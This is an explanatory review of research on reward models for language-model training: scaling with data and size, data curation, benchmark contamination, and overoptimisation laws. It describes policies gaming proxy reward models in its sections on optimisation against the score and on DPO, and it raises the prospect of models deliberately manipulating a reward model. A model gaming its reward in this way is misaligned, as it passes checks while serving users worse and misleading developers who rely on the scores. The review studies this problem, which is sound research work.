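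Length is also sometimes a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. A reward model therefore has to learn which prompts need a detailed answer.

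These results suggest that more data helps reward models notice flaws that test designers have planted, but that the content of the data matters at least as much. The tests also use a fixed set of flaws, while a policy in training can keep finding new mistakes to exploit.

### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

Stack Exchange holds a limited number of questions. WorldPM's 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, whereas language models routinely pre-train on trillions. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that doesn't depend on votes. It trains a reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two responses.

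The idea comes from the reward with a KL penalty, r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. The policy that maximises its average value is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

so, apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward measures how much more likely a response is under the ideal policy than under the starting one. Dou and colleagues inferred that a reward model could learn to measure how close a policy is to a target policy. This motivates their training task but does not prove that it will work, because recognising an author is not the same as estimating that ratio.

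Each training example starts with the opening of a passage from ordinary text, which one language model continues twice and another continues once. The reward model reads the opening, one continuation as a reference and another as a candidate, and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry loss trains it to give a higher score to the candidate from the same model as the reference. The continuations came from 184 models and training checkpoints, and the larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of them.

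A short second stage used 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three responses. The best response served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst.

Dou and colleagues fitted power laws to the first stage using five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

where L is the loss on held-out data, N is the number of parameters and C is the amount of computation. Both curves fit closely, explaining about 99% of the variation. But the exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss would take roughly 12 million times as many parameters. The fits also stop short of the models that the team released, which have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, and they describe how well a model tells policies apart, not how well it predicts what people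 prefer.

After the first stage of training alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model predicted preferences with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for a commercial text-similarity model that measured how similar each candidate was to the reference. Training on the 150,000 human rankings raised POLAR's accuracy to 74.0%.

The benefit of the first stage was clearer in reinforcement learning. The table shows the average score of an 8-billion-parameter policy over 20 benchmarks after training against different reward models.

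| Reward model | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, human rankings only, no reference | 59.7 |
| WorldPM, 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs | 60.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, human rankings only, with reference | 60.8 |
| POLAR, 7 billion parameters, both stages, with reference | 63.2 |

Telling policies apart added 2.4 points, and the reference answer added about 1. This makes the comparison with WorldPM uneven, because POLAR had an answer from a strong model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, for every training prompt. But the references were not enough by themselves, since the same policy's average stayed at 56.4 when the researchers trained it to imitate them directly.

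Relying on a reference also brings back a form of style bias. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the question is how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer giving the correct count, three. A slight rewording of that sentence scores −1.3. A correct answer that first spells out the word letter by letter scores −6.5, and a one-sentence wrong answer scores −9.5. The scores rank the answers correctly, but the gap between the two correct answers (5.2) is larger than the gap between the spelled-out answer and the wrong one (3.0).

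POLAR reduces the need for human labels but not the computation required. The first stage for the 7-billion-parameter model took 912 high-end GPUs about 175 hours, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning on the human rankings took about eight GPU-hours.

### Training on web text without human labels

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used much less data, only 11 million tokens, and no preference labels. They split each passage of maths-related web text in two and treated the real continuation as the preferred response to the opening. The rejected responses were the continuations of other passages in the same batch, so a batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 preference pairs.

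Training on text that could be cut mid-sentence raised the average RewardBench 2 score by up to 7.7 points over the starting model, while cutting only between sentences raised it by 0.8. Fan and colleagues explain that cutting only between sentences left batches of unrelated passages, so the wrong continuations were easy to spot. When cuts could fall mid-sentence, many wrong continuations came from the same document as the right one, so the model had to check whether the text actually followed.

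The gains were largest on maths, at up to 16.1 points, but the models started from low scores. The final models scored between 33 and 57 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25. The best, with 7 billion parameters, still trailed a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 0.6 billion, which scored 61.

Fan and colleagues also trained policies against their best reward model and, as a control, against one with the same backbone but a random, untrained final row. A 3-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on competition maths rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the trained reward model and to 39.9% with the control. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the reward model had learned from web text. A random row may still favour useful features that the backbone already represents, such as whether a solution is complete.

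The trained reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on the same test from 42.3% to 43.7%, and the untrained one raised it to 42.8%. The better of two Skywork models, trained on curated preference pairs, raised it to 46.5%.

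## Skywork-Reward-V2: cleaner data and smaller models

Skywork AI cleaned up preference pairs that were already public, whereas WorldPM and POLAR drew on new sources of training data. In *Skywork-Reward*, which describes the company's first reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gathered about 378,000 pairs and kept roughly 80,000, mostly pairs that an existing reward model rated highly, with extra weight on maths and code. They then trained two language models on the pairs before and after filtering, and on a mixture of 700,000 pairs that another team had assembled. The table shows the RewardBench scores.

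| Training pairs | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000, other team's mixture | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000, before filtering | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000, after filtering | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The smallest dataset gave the best scores. The team tried seven alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss, and none scored higher.

### Had open reward models stalled?

In 2025 the same company argued in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that open reward models had barely improved since September 2024, mainly because of poor preference data. Of the 20 top models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. Raising RewardBench scores from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. Several teams had modified the loss or the architecture of 27-billion-parameter Gemma reward models, but the original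 Skywork version still had the best average score.

This evidence shows that the leading models resembled one another, which would also happen if everyone copied the leader. Training the same language model on different data is a better test. The revised version of Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model averaged 69.1 across seven benchmarks, and the same language model averaged 85.8 when trained on the new data instead.

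### Curating 40 million pairs

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, language models had written the prompt, the responses or both. Curation began with a human-guided stage of eight rounds, which covered about a million pairs. A round worked roughly as follows:

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair.
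2. Human annotators labelled some of the pairs using these notes. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but the final judgment was theirs.
3. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs labelled by people. For each test pair, it computed p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved eight if p was 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair with p = 0.6 therefore brought in four new ones, and a pair with p = 0.95 brought in one.
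4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs. Each saw up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples and judged more than once, and the team combined the votes.

The retrieval rule sent most of the labelling effort to the kinds of pairs that the reward model was getting wrong.

An automatic stage then processed the tens of millions of remaining pairs without new human labels. It used the best reward model from the earlier rounds and a second one trained only on human-verified pairs. Language models judged a pair only when the best model disagreed with its existing label, again with the help of human-labelled examples. The team kept a pair only if its label matched the choice of the second model and the choice of either the best model or the language models. About 26 million pairs passed.

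This method could be circular, because reward models choose the data that trains later reward models. To check, the team asked people to judge samples of the pairs the filter had sorted. The judges agreed with the original label on 86% of the pairs the filter kept, and disagreed with it on 92% of the pairs it marked as mislabelled. With the team's two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

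The human effort was small compared with the size of the dataset. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 100,000 labels. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the total cost would have been between $10,000 and $70,000.

The process also removed a lot of disagreement, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The developers acknowledge that their guidelines may leave out minority preferences. In early experiments, they found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as formatting.

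### Separating amount from quality

To find out which part of the process mattered, the team trained reward models on several versions of the data as it accumulated over the eight human-guided rounds. The table shows the models' average benchmark scores.

| Version of the data | Before the first round | After the eighth round |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by reward model and language models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
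| Full curation | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Full curation, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Extra data did almost nothing without curation. A model trained with another 12 million uncurated pairs still did not beat the one trained on the starting set alone. In a separate test, a reward model trained on all the popular public datasets combined scored 68.9, below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

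Adding more curated data kept improving the models, and the largest gains came in the automatic stage, which added the most pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. However, these results do not isolate the effect of quantity, because each round also targeted the current model's weaknesses.

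The benefit of human labels depended on how people made them. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points from a starting value of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the notes, and 3.2 points under the full protocol with search engines and language models. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain probably isn't.

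### Relevance, variety and random errors

Other experiments also show that a larger dataset is not always better. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs, using language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the data usually improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but it often left RewardBench scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better RewardBench results than training on 140,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. SafeRLHF was best for safety, Anthropic's dataset for reasoning, and UltraFeedback, which has AI-written labels, for chat.

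Shen and colleagues also reversed some of the labels at random. With 30% reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The Bradley–Terry model suggests how to resolve the apparent conflict with Skywork's large gains from correcting labels. If 90% of people prefer response A, the ideal score gap is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels lowers the share that favour A to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, and the gap to log(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66. A still scores higher, so accuracy barely changes. In the experiments, they did find that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

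Errors that most labellers share do not cancel in this way. The broken web addresses that Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred are one example. Most of Skywork's raw data came from language models, which can also share errors, and this may be one reason human correction helped so much. Random errors can also do harm, because they shrink the gaps between scores, which can slow the policy's learning.

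Variety in the training data matters as well. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions. In one series, they used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the total. For the same number of training examples, more questions gave better best-of-n results than more solutions per question. The difference was larger when the reward model chose among 64 answers than among four.

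In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy, but most of the improvement on reasoning tasks came early in training. Raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, which they attributed to a shortage of good prompts.

### Scores by size

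Skywork trained its new reward models on the same 26 million pairs, using language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The table gives their averages over seven benchmarks, along with the average for the best earlier open model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
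| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| INF-ORM (best earlier open model) | 70 billion | 73.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. It scored lower on RewardBench (90.3 against 95.1) and RewardBench 2 (68.3 against 76.5), so better data did not make up for the difference in size on every benchmark.

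Within each family, the larger model scored higher in 34 of 35 comparisons, which cover five steps up in size on seven benchmarks each. In the Qwen3 family, the gains shrank from about 2.9 points per doubling of parameters among the smallest models to 1.5 among the largest. The Llama family did not slow down in this way, as its biggest gain came between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The choice of language model also made a large difference. At 8 billion parameters, Llama scored 6.5 points more than Qwen3 on identical data, which is more than Qwen3 gained by growing from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

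### Do scalar reward models gain from size?

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes reward models that reason in words before judging, reported that scaling showed no advantage for scalar models "in some cases". It gave two examples, using average scores over three benchmarks. InternLM2's reward models scored 73.9 with 7 billion parameters and 73.6 with 20 billion. Skywork's first reward models scored 77.5 with 8 billion parameters and 73.8 with 27 billion.

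Dou and colleagues list the same 2.4 million preference pairs as training data for both InternLM2 models and the same 80,000 for both Skywork models. The Skywork comparison is still flawed because the smaller model is a Llama and the larger one a Gemma. In the new Skywork series, switching families can change the score more than adding several billion parameters does.

The reported benchmark scores also differ. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues reported 60.2 for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, while the Skywork team reported 69.5. By the Skywork team's measurements, the two models nearly tie on the three-benchmark average, with 77.8 for the smaller and 77.3 for the larger. Across all seven benchmarks, the larger model is slightly ahead, by 70.5 to 70.1.

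InternLM2 is a fairer test because its models come from the same family. The versions with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters averaged 58.8, 65.2 and 67.1 on the seven benchmarks. The 20-billion version did worse than the 7-billion version on two benchmarks, including RMB, which had a large weight in the three-benchmark average.

Larger reward models have also produced better policies, though not on every task. Hou and colleagues trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. With PPO and four sampled responses per prompt, the policy's average score on five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger one. The smaller reward model gave better results on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general helpfulness. Hou and colleagues suspect the larger one had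 overfitted to noise in the preference labels.

Scalar reward models usually improve with size when the data and the model family stay the same, but the gains are modest and better data can outweigh them. In Skywork's own reinforcement learning tests, policies trained with its old 27-billion-parameter reward model scored about 3 points higher than those trained with the old 8-billion one. Policies trained with the new 4-billion-parameter reward model scored a further 1.2 to 3.8 points higher. Skywork did not train any new models above 8 billion parameters because of the cost, so this series doesn't show how much better a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would be.

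### What public benchmarks cannot show

Benchmark prompts can leak into public training data. After Skywork released its first dataset, the RewardBench team found that about 5,000 of its prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark's. Llama 3.1 had generated these prompts, and the team suspected that its training data included the benchmark's prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs and retrained both reward models. Their RewardBench scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3, so the overlap had probably not inflated the original scores. The 700,000-pair mixture also contained about 15,000 matching prompts.

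The team removed every pair from the new dataset that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt in any of its benchmarks. A later search for shorter matches in both prompts and responses found no further contamination. These searches can miss paraphrases, and they don't cover the data the underlying language model was trained on before reward training. If Llama was trained on benchmark prompts, that could also help explain its lead over Qwen3, though a model can't learn from the prompts alone which response is correct.

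Similar language models can also label both a benchmark and the training data. GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind RMB, and its successor GPT-4o helped label Skywork's pairs, so a reward model could score well by learning which responses these language models rate highly. Skywork ran a separate test against human judgments, in which its best 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. This supports the claim of real improvement, but the test set is private.

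A good average score can also hide a specific weakness. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.7 on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead reward models. But in the *BiasReducer* tests, the same model usually scored the longer answer higher when people preferred the shorter one.

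## What happens when a model is optimised against the score

Benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training can learn to write responses that the reward model overrates. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result here is overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

Anthropic's test with two reward models could show roughly when a policy had started to exploit one of them, but not how good its responses were. Measuring response quality would take human comparisons at many stages of optimisation, for many reward models. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers found a cheaper way to measure it.

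### A reward model in place of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. As with human comparisons, the labels recorded only which response was preferred.

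The team optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one point is one standard deviation. Because the gold model could easily score any number of responses, the team could track both scores throughout optimisation. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

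### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how fast that progress diminishes. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The values of α and β depend on both the proxy and the method.

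For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n. Rank everything the policy might write by proxy score, and let u be the share of responses that a given response beats. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over the selected responses. The average of log u is −1/n, so

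KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, nearly 1 less than the rougher estimate log n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a policy always writes the same response, best-of-n changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

The best-of-n law peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence at that point is 6.25, which corresponds to n of about 1,400.

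| n | KL divergence | d | Gold gain (α = 1, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 samples give about 80% of the best possible gain. The gain would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and equals βd there. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8. Raising β to 0.5, which represents a slightly less robust proxy, moves the peak to d = 2.7 and lowers the gain to 1.4.

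The formulas come from curve fitting, not theory. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero. The researchers tried alternatives without this flaw, but those formulas extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They found no good formula for the proxy reward.

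### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. On this fit, a larger reward model doesn't improve the policy any faster at the start, but the policy can be optimised further before it stops improving.

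More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Reusing the same data didn't help much:

| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The last two proxies trained for the same number of steps, so the difference came from new comparisons. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. The finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they warned that it might be a quirk of their setup. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

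Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy was no quicker to exploit the reward model, although only two sizes were tested.

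The KL penalty, which developers add partly to prevent overoptimisation, did not change the gold reward that policies reached at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because it only chooses among that policy's responses. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the last, and the policy can also drift in ways that do not affect the reward. KL divergence is therefore useful only for comparing runs of the same method. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward, where reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

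### Selecting on noise

Some shortfall is inevitable even if a reward model has no systematic flaw. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus random noise Z. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score favours good responses, but it also favours responses with lucky noise. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score s is

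E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the gold score X and the noise Z both average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.5. The expected gold score is then 2/3 of the proxy score. A response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2, and the remaining point is expected to be noise. At a proxy score of 6, the expected gold score is 4. The gap grows as the proxy score rises, but the expected gold score never falls.

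The gold score did fall in the experiments, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues suggested that noise accounts for part of the gap between proxy and gold scores from the beginning, while the later decline comes mostly from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping.

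Noise alone can cause a decline if extreme errors are common enough. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which kinds of error do this. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A good response scores s when its error is s − 1, and a bad one when its error is s. The odds that a response scoring s is good therefore depend on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1.

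| How errors are distributed | Odds of a good response at s = 5 | At s = 10 | As s rises further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 90 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 | Grow without limit |
| Laplace, density falls as e^(−t) | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Stay the same |
| Heavy-tailed, density falls as 1/t³ | 2.0 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | Fall towards 1 to 1 |

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, sampling more responses and selecting the highest-scoring one always helps. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the gain levels off. If they are heavy-tailed, the highest scores eventually come almost entirely from huge errors, and the selected response is no better than a random one.

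A KL penalty doesn't prevent over-optimisation when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that, even with the penalty, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors. But light-tailed errors that are independent of quality cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so independence probably fails in practice. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed but larger for bad responses, heavy selection can leave the user worse off than picking a response at random. In their simulations of such errors, heavy selection lowered quality even for one proxy with 83% rank accuracy.

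Declines seem to be rare in practice when n is modest and the answers are checkable. Gui and colleagues analysed pools of 32 responses per prompt on maths, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, and found only a few declines, all in code generation. In a second experiment, four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to maths problems, and there was no statistically supported decline when the models read both the question and the answer. When one of them read only the answers to competition problems, its results peaked at n = 4 and were about six percentage points lower by n = 256. A curve that is still rising at the largest n tested may turn down at larger n.

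### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved in September 2026 suggests a simple pattern for the largest possible gain, which grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The proof, which assumes normally distributed qualities with spread σ, has two parts.

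The part about K uses a general inequality. If a policy moves a distance K from a starting policy that contains no information about quality, its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. Increasing t shrinks the first term and raises the second. The limit is lowest when the two are equal, at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).

The limit depends on M because M determines how many responses the data covers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a share p of them is relevant to the prompt, the data gives information about roughly 2pM candidates, and the policy can only treat every other response as average. At best, the policy picks the top candidate. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m), and here m ≈ 2pM, so the limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of M.

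The paper also shows that a policy can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons, and then picking the best relevant response from the resulting ranking. For large M and K, this comes within a factor of √2 of the limit. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins also works, because the noise averages out as the number of comparisons grows.

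The KL budget should therefore grow with log(pM). Each tenfold increase in data justifies raising the budget by about 2.3. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one adds drift without adding information. The theory does not give a starting budget, because nobody can measure p directly.

To test the law, the team repeated Gao's design at a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt, so larger training sets covered more prompts. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy reached at any n. They also tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which weights each of the same responses by e raised to a multiple of its proxy score.

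For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels and optimised with best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. The square root of M explained 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. The results were similar for the reweighting method and the larger proxies.

If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, it grows very slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.55, or about 26%. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add 17%. Held-out loss can make the returns from more data look better, as in WorldPM, where each doubling of the data cut the loss on planted flaws by about the same percentage.

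The evidence for the square root of log M is much weaker than the evidence for slow growth. In the first experiment, log M explained 99.0% of the variation and its square root explained 99.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The square root fitted the two larger proxies significantly better when the labels were noise-free, but real labels are noisy. When the team added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than its square root did (95.4% against 95.1% for best-of-n), but the square root fitted the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy better by about half a percentage point. The team did not report a noisy test for the largest proxy.

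The two forms are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If both curves start and end at the same points, the gap between them never exceeds about 4% of the total rise. Aouad and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy, it takes more comparisons for the square-root pattern to become clear. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and the law fitted even though they were not.

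### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

Both sets of experiments measure success by another reward model's score. In an example from Gao and colleagues that shows the difficulty with this, a 12-million-parameter proxy picks the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
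| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is "a sponge", but the proxy stops choosing it after n = 10. The gold model also gives its highest score to the pothole. The trends are clear only in averages over many prompts, but this riddle shows that the gold score can rise while the answer gets worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels. It leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, which may be more serious. Human annotators can prefer an answer that merely looks good, as Anthropic's did with broken web addresses.

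In the 2022 experiments, the proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3 models, so they may have shared errors. If they did, the gold score would miss some of the damage. The laws may also stop holding for more capable policies. Gao and colleagues did not think the models of 2022 could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned against extrapolating to systems that could.

Work with human ratings has confirmed only the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used datasets in which several people had rated the same items, mainly summaries, translations and stories. They proved that, for gentle optimisation, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

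A√K + BK

where K is again the KL divergence. Since d is the square root of K, this is the best-of-n law with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The coefficient A is √2 times the covariance between the proxy score and human-rated quality, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. They estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with A alone.

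But they checked the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. A negative B in this range means the gain is starting to level off, but doesn't show whether it will later fall. Nobody has yet measured the full rise and fall with human judgments the way Gao and colleagues did with a gold model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can also train a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula behind POLAR. In that formula, the reward is β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. DPO replaces the ideal policy π* with the policy being trained and uses the result as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same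 prompt, and the loss trains the policy directly.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can overoptimise even though it has no proxy to query. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

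As the KL divergence grew, the share of comparisons that the models won rose and then fell. Under weaker penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and its largest model showed little or none.

The 2022 reinforcement learning law fitted these results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. A model's accuracy on preference pairs did not help predict how good its summaries would be.

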